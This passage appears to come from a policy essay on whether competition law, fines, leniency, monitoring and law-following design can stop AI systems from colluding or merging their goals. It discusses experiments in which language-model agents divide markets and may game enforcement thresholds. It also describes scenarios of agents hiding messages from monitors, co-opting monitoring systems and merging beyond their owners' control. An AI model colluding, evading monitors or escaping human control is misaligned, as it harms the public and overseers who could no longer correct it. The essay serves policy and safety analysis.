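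The drafters would have to decide which changes of goal the law should cover. Two delivery companies' systems that work together to get a parcel across a border temporarily share a goal, and nobody would want to stop them. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, call the difficulty of separating harmful collusion from useful cooperation the boundary problem. They think the line may have to be drawn separately for each field.

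### How large a penalty would have to be

A penalty deters a self-interested agent when its expected cost is at least as large as the gain from breaking the rule. *Institutional AI* writes the condition as

pS ≥ G,

where p is the chance that the authority detects the conduct and imposes the penalty, S is the size of the penalty, and G is the gain.

In *Antitrust After the Coming Wave* (2024), the law professor Daniel Crane cites estimates that authorities detect fewer than 20 percent of human cartels. At a 20 percent detection rate, the penalty must be at least five times the gain to deter a cartel. If customers lose as much as the cartel gains, America's triple damages alone deter only when the chance of paying them is at least one in three.

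Even the largest possible penalty may not deter a handshake. In the 60–40 example, merging raises the paperclip system's expected output from 7.2 clips to 10 and the thumbtack system's from 4.8 tacks to 10. If an authority confiscates everything when it detects a merger, but has only a 20 percent chance of detecting one, merging still yields an average of 8 clips and 8 tacks, so both systems go ahead. Because either system can stop the merger by refusing, the authority needs to deter only the paperclip system, which gains less. That requires a detection chance above 28 percent.

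This calculation assumes that the penalty falls on whoever decides to merge. In practice, a court would fine the firm that owns the system. If the system counts each dollar its owner loses as ten cents, and the chance of detection is 20 percent, the fine must be 50 times the gain to deter it. If the system gives the owner's losses no weight at all, no fine will deter it. A fine could still persuade the owner to monitor and retrain the system, but only while the owner is able to.

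Legal control is also less likely to work if systems merge quickly. An authority with a 1 percent chance of noticing a violation on any given day will catch 97 percent of cartels that last a year. If two systems can merge within a day and then put themselves beyond the authority's reach, it will catch only 1 percent of such mergers. And if the merger ends the owners' control, fining anyone would not change what the merged system does. Punishing the former owners for carelessness might make other owners more careful, but it would not stop the merged system.

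### Written bans and enforced fines in a simulated market

*Institutional AI* compared forbidding coordination with punishing it. Two language-model agents, which could not message each other, ran competing firms and each decided how much of two products to make. The main sign of coordination was market division, in which each firm specializes in one product and leaves the other to its rival. The paper scored each run from 0 (no evidence of coordination) to 4 (severe). A run scored 4 if, for example, a firm specialized more than two and a half times as much as it would under competition.

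The market ran 90 times under each of three sets of rules. The first had no rule about coordination. The second put a written ban in the agents' instructions. Under the third, a program checked each round's public results against fixed thresholds and imposed warnings, then fines, then suspension from the market. Agents could earn back their good standing.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
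|---|---|---|---|
| **Average score** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| **Runs scored 3 or 4** | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| **Runs scored 4** | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The written ban had little effect overall, and its effect varied by model. The average score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok-4 Fast agents but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents. Penalties lowered the score in all six combinations of models.

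The program imposed 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. The agents often broke the rules first and changed their behavior after paying, so the threat of penalties alone does not explain their compliance.

The experiment made enforcement unusually easy. The program had access to every quantity and price, and it deducted fines directly from the profit the agents were trying to maximize. A first fine took 35 percent of a firm's profit for the round, which is enough to deter coordination that raises profit by up to about 54 percent if detection is certain. At the 20 percent detection rate for human cartels, the same fine deters coordination only for gains of less than about 8 percent.

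The program also looked for specialization and concentration, the same things the researchers used to score the runs. The lower scores show that the agents avoided the patterns the program punished, but the agents might have coordinated in ways it did not measure. The paper acknowledges that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. A far more capable system would be better at gaming them.

The result is good evidence that a market operator can discipline today's agents with automatic fines. It is much weaker evidence that fines could stop agents from merging their goals, because the agents in the experiment could not merge, change their goals, or leave the market to escape a fine.

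### Which tools against human cartels carry over

Idowu and colleagues sort the tools people use against collusion into five groups and suggest a version of each for AI agents. Their study is conceptual, and they test none of these proposals. The last column of the table applies each tool to a handshake.

| Tool | Version for AI agents | Use against a handshake |
|---|---|---|
| **Sanctions** | Lower the agent's reward, remove its tools, or bar it from the market | Weak once the merged system is beyond control |
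| **Leniency and whistleblowing** | Give immunity or a reward to the first agent that reports the others | Possible before the merger, but not after it |
| **Monitoring and auditing** | Record messages, actions and memory, and audit at random | Could reveal negotiations, but not silent prediction |
| **Market design** | Limit messages, hide rivals' moves, and keep changing the participants | Makes contact harder, but prediction may still work |
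| **Governance** | Require documentation, independent oversight, gradual release and an off switch | Useful while people can still intervene |

Sanctions depend on identifying the offender. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can copy an agent, alter it slightly, and release it as a new one with a clean record. A handshake in which two sanctioned systems build a successor would add to this problem, because a court would have to decide whether the successor inherits their penalties. A statute could require that it does, as a company may inherit another's debts in a merger, but an authority would first have to trace where the successor came from.

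Leniency looks more promising than the others at the negotiating stage. It works on human cartels because each member keeps its own interests and can gain by betraying the rest. The truck manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel to the Commission. Two systems discussing a merger still have separate interests too. In the 60–40 example, the paperclip system would prefer reporting the offer to accepting it if the reward were worth more than 2.8 clips. The incentive to inform disappears after the merger.

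Agents might abuse the reward by filing false reports about rivals, or by taking turns colluding and confessing to collect the money. An authority would also need to verify agents' reports, and agents can't always supply the documents and testimony that a human informant can.

All five tools weaken as AI systems become more capable. Idowu and colleagues expect agents to learn which patterns monitors look for and to hide messages in ordinary text. They also warn that monitoring software may be drawn into the collusion, so an authority that used AI systems to detect handshakes would have to make sure those systems did not take part in them.

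### Whether AI systems would have reasons to keep the law

People obey many laws they could break without being caught, partly because they benefit from living under those laws. The economist Robin Hanson hopes AI systems will too. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares choosing what future robots should be like with choosing a country to live in. A sensible emigrant looks for people who will trade with her and not rob her, and worries little about whether they share her values. Once robots are far more capable than people, humans will be like retirees in a foreign country, who have few skills to sell and so depend on their neighbors to respect their property.

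Hanson hopes that humans will be safe if robots "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with humans. Robots that depend on property rights with one another would have a reason not to weaken those rights by robbing people.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a reply to Hanson, argues that a powerful AI would take a person's property if its value to the AI, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeded the value of whatever the person might produce with it. If a piece of land were worth $100 to the AI and a person would use it to produce $10 of goods, theft would be profitable only if it cost less than $90. A law that AI systems need for their own affairs could raise the cost above that level, because each theft would make the law less reliable for everyone.

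Another response, *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, rightly objects that an AI that wanted people to be happy would in principle be far better for them than one that only traded with them. But Hanson's proposal is still worth having if nobody can reliably give an AI the right values.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that law, compromise and trade emerge fairly reliably among agents with different values and unequal power, because working within a legal system usually leaves even the strong better off than war would. Some AI systems may coordinate better with each other than with people, but that alone would not necessarily destroy the legal system. Barnett also expects the ability to coordinate to improve gradually. He thinks humans will hand over control of the world when AI systems are only modestly better at coordinating than people are. Near-perfect coordination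 would come later, so humans would not have to deal with it while they are still in charge.

A critic replied to Barnett that gradual improvement could still end with many systems acting as one. Barnett answered that people would see power becoming more concentrated and could pull back before the harm became too great. They would have to notice in time, but competition authorities still cannot say how common coordination is even among pricing agents. Barnett also leaves open what happens to people after the handover, when they would be least able to enforce the law despite needing it most.

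Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, challenges Hanson's condition in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. If AI systems can settle their conflicts by merging their goals, they will have no reason to use law to keep the peace among themselves. Trying to preserve today's legal institutions for their benefit would then probably be futile. In the land example, theft would no longer damage anything the AI systems needed, so its cost could fall below $90.

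Dai's conclusion follows if nearly all the systems that matter can merge easily. If merging is hard, or if systems cannot verify one another's goals, they may still find courts and contracts useful. But even partial merging would be a problem for Hanson's argument, which requires the systems to keep using a law that also covers humans. If a hundred systems merged into two, the two might still want rules between them, but they could write rules that protected only each other's property.

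### Regulating the goals themselves

Crane doubts that competition law in its present form can survive advanced AI. He expects firms to get better at avoiding detection faster than authorities get better at catching them, and profit-seeking software to reach cartel prices without anything a court could call an agreement. He thinks merger review will last longest, because companies that want to combine must still notify the authorities, but it too will lose importance if the leading firms can grow without buying others. AI systems that merge their goals might escape merger review as well, since this need not change who owns either company.

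Crane considers one response, requiring competition inside a firm. A monopolist would have to give the AI running each of its units a separate goal and make each unit decide independently. That would reverse *Copperweld* and amount to a ban on merging goals within one company. Crane thinks it would probably fail, because the units' systems could learn to collude just as separate firms' systems do.

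Crane prefers to regulate the goal an AI is given. A public authority could require a dominant firm's system to maximize the total benefit to society and divide it among owners, workers and customers by a set formula. Crane reasons that a human manager's motives are hidden, while an AI's programmed goal is open to inspection. If so, an inspector could detect that AI systems had merged their goals by checking whether a system's goal had changed.

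This works best for software with an explicit goal. An inspector can read a language model's instructions, but training also shapes its behavior, which may not match those instructions. Crane's remedy would also come close to merging the systems' goals by law. If every large firm's system had to maximize the same measure of social benefit, the systems would already share a goal, though one chosen by a public body.

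### Designing agents to obey

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes relying less on punishment. The law would impose duties directly on AI agents and require developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders, at least where the stakes are high, as in government. The agents would otherwise stay loyal to their principals. The paper compares this to a speed bump, which slows drivers without anyone having to catch them. It also notes that human agents have no duty to obey unlawful instructions, and that states grant corporate charters only for lawful purposes.

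Their proposal avoids several weaknesses of the deterrence condition. A system that refuses to merge illegally would refuse even if no one would detect the merger or its owner couldn't pay a fine. The proposal would also help where owners are hard to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that immunity rules often protect governments and their employees from liability, so fines would do little to stop two states' military systems from merging.

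The proposal could also avoid the dispute over whether software can have a meeting of minds. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the law could define some offenses for AI agents by what they do, without the mental state it requires of people. A legislature could similarly forbid an agent to adopt a competitor's goals without approval, whatever the agent understood. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, says the proposal's main innovation is to give agents legal duties without the full rights of a legal person.

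Present American law may forbid neither the booksellers' silent coordination nor a handshake reached by prediction alone. Designing agents to follow the law therefore makes its drafting more important, because that design would not stop them from doing what the statute fails to forbid.

The larger difficulty is technical. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents will not follow the law by default and that current training methods give no strong guarantee that they will. The written ban in the Cournot experiment is a small warning, although it was only a paragraph in a prompt and O'Keefe and colleagues have much more thorough design in mind. Scholars are still working out the details, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) collects ideas from more than forty of them without claiming a consensus.

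Competition could also lead developers to abandon such designs. Dai observes that a system that lets humans shut it down or change it could not merge with one that doesn't, or with one that accepts human control on different terms. This helps anyone trying to prevent AI systems from merging their goals. But if merging makes systems more powerful, those that accept human control will fall behind those that don't, and their developers will be tempted to remove that control. The same pressure would apply to systems that refuse to merge because the law forbids it.

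AI companies might therefore want to adopt such restrictions together, or slow down together until the restrictions work, but cartel law readily applies to open agreements of that kind. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that a court could treat a joint pause as an agreement to limit output, which is illegal per se, whereas a company that pauses alone makes no agreement. The commitments and checks that would make a joint pause effective would also help prove the agreement. Arguing that the pause protects the public might not be a successful defense, because in *National Society of Professional Engineers* the Supreme Court rejected a safety defense of a ban on competitive bidding. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward AI companies, but that the risk of years of litigation and triple damages could still deter them. Most of the antitrust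 experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption for such cooperation, though many would welcome official guidance. If the companies' AI systems instead coordinated by predicting one another, there might be no agreement to challenge.
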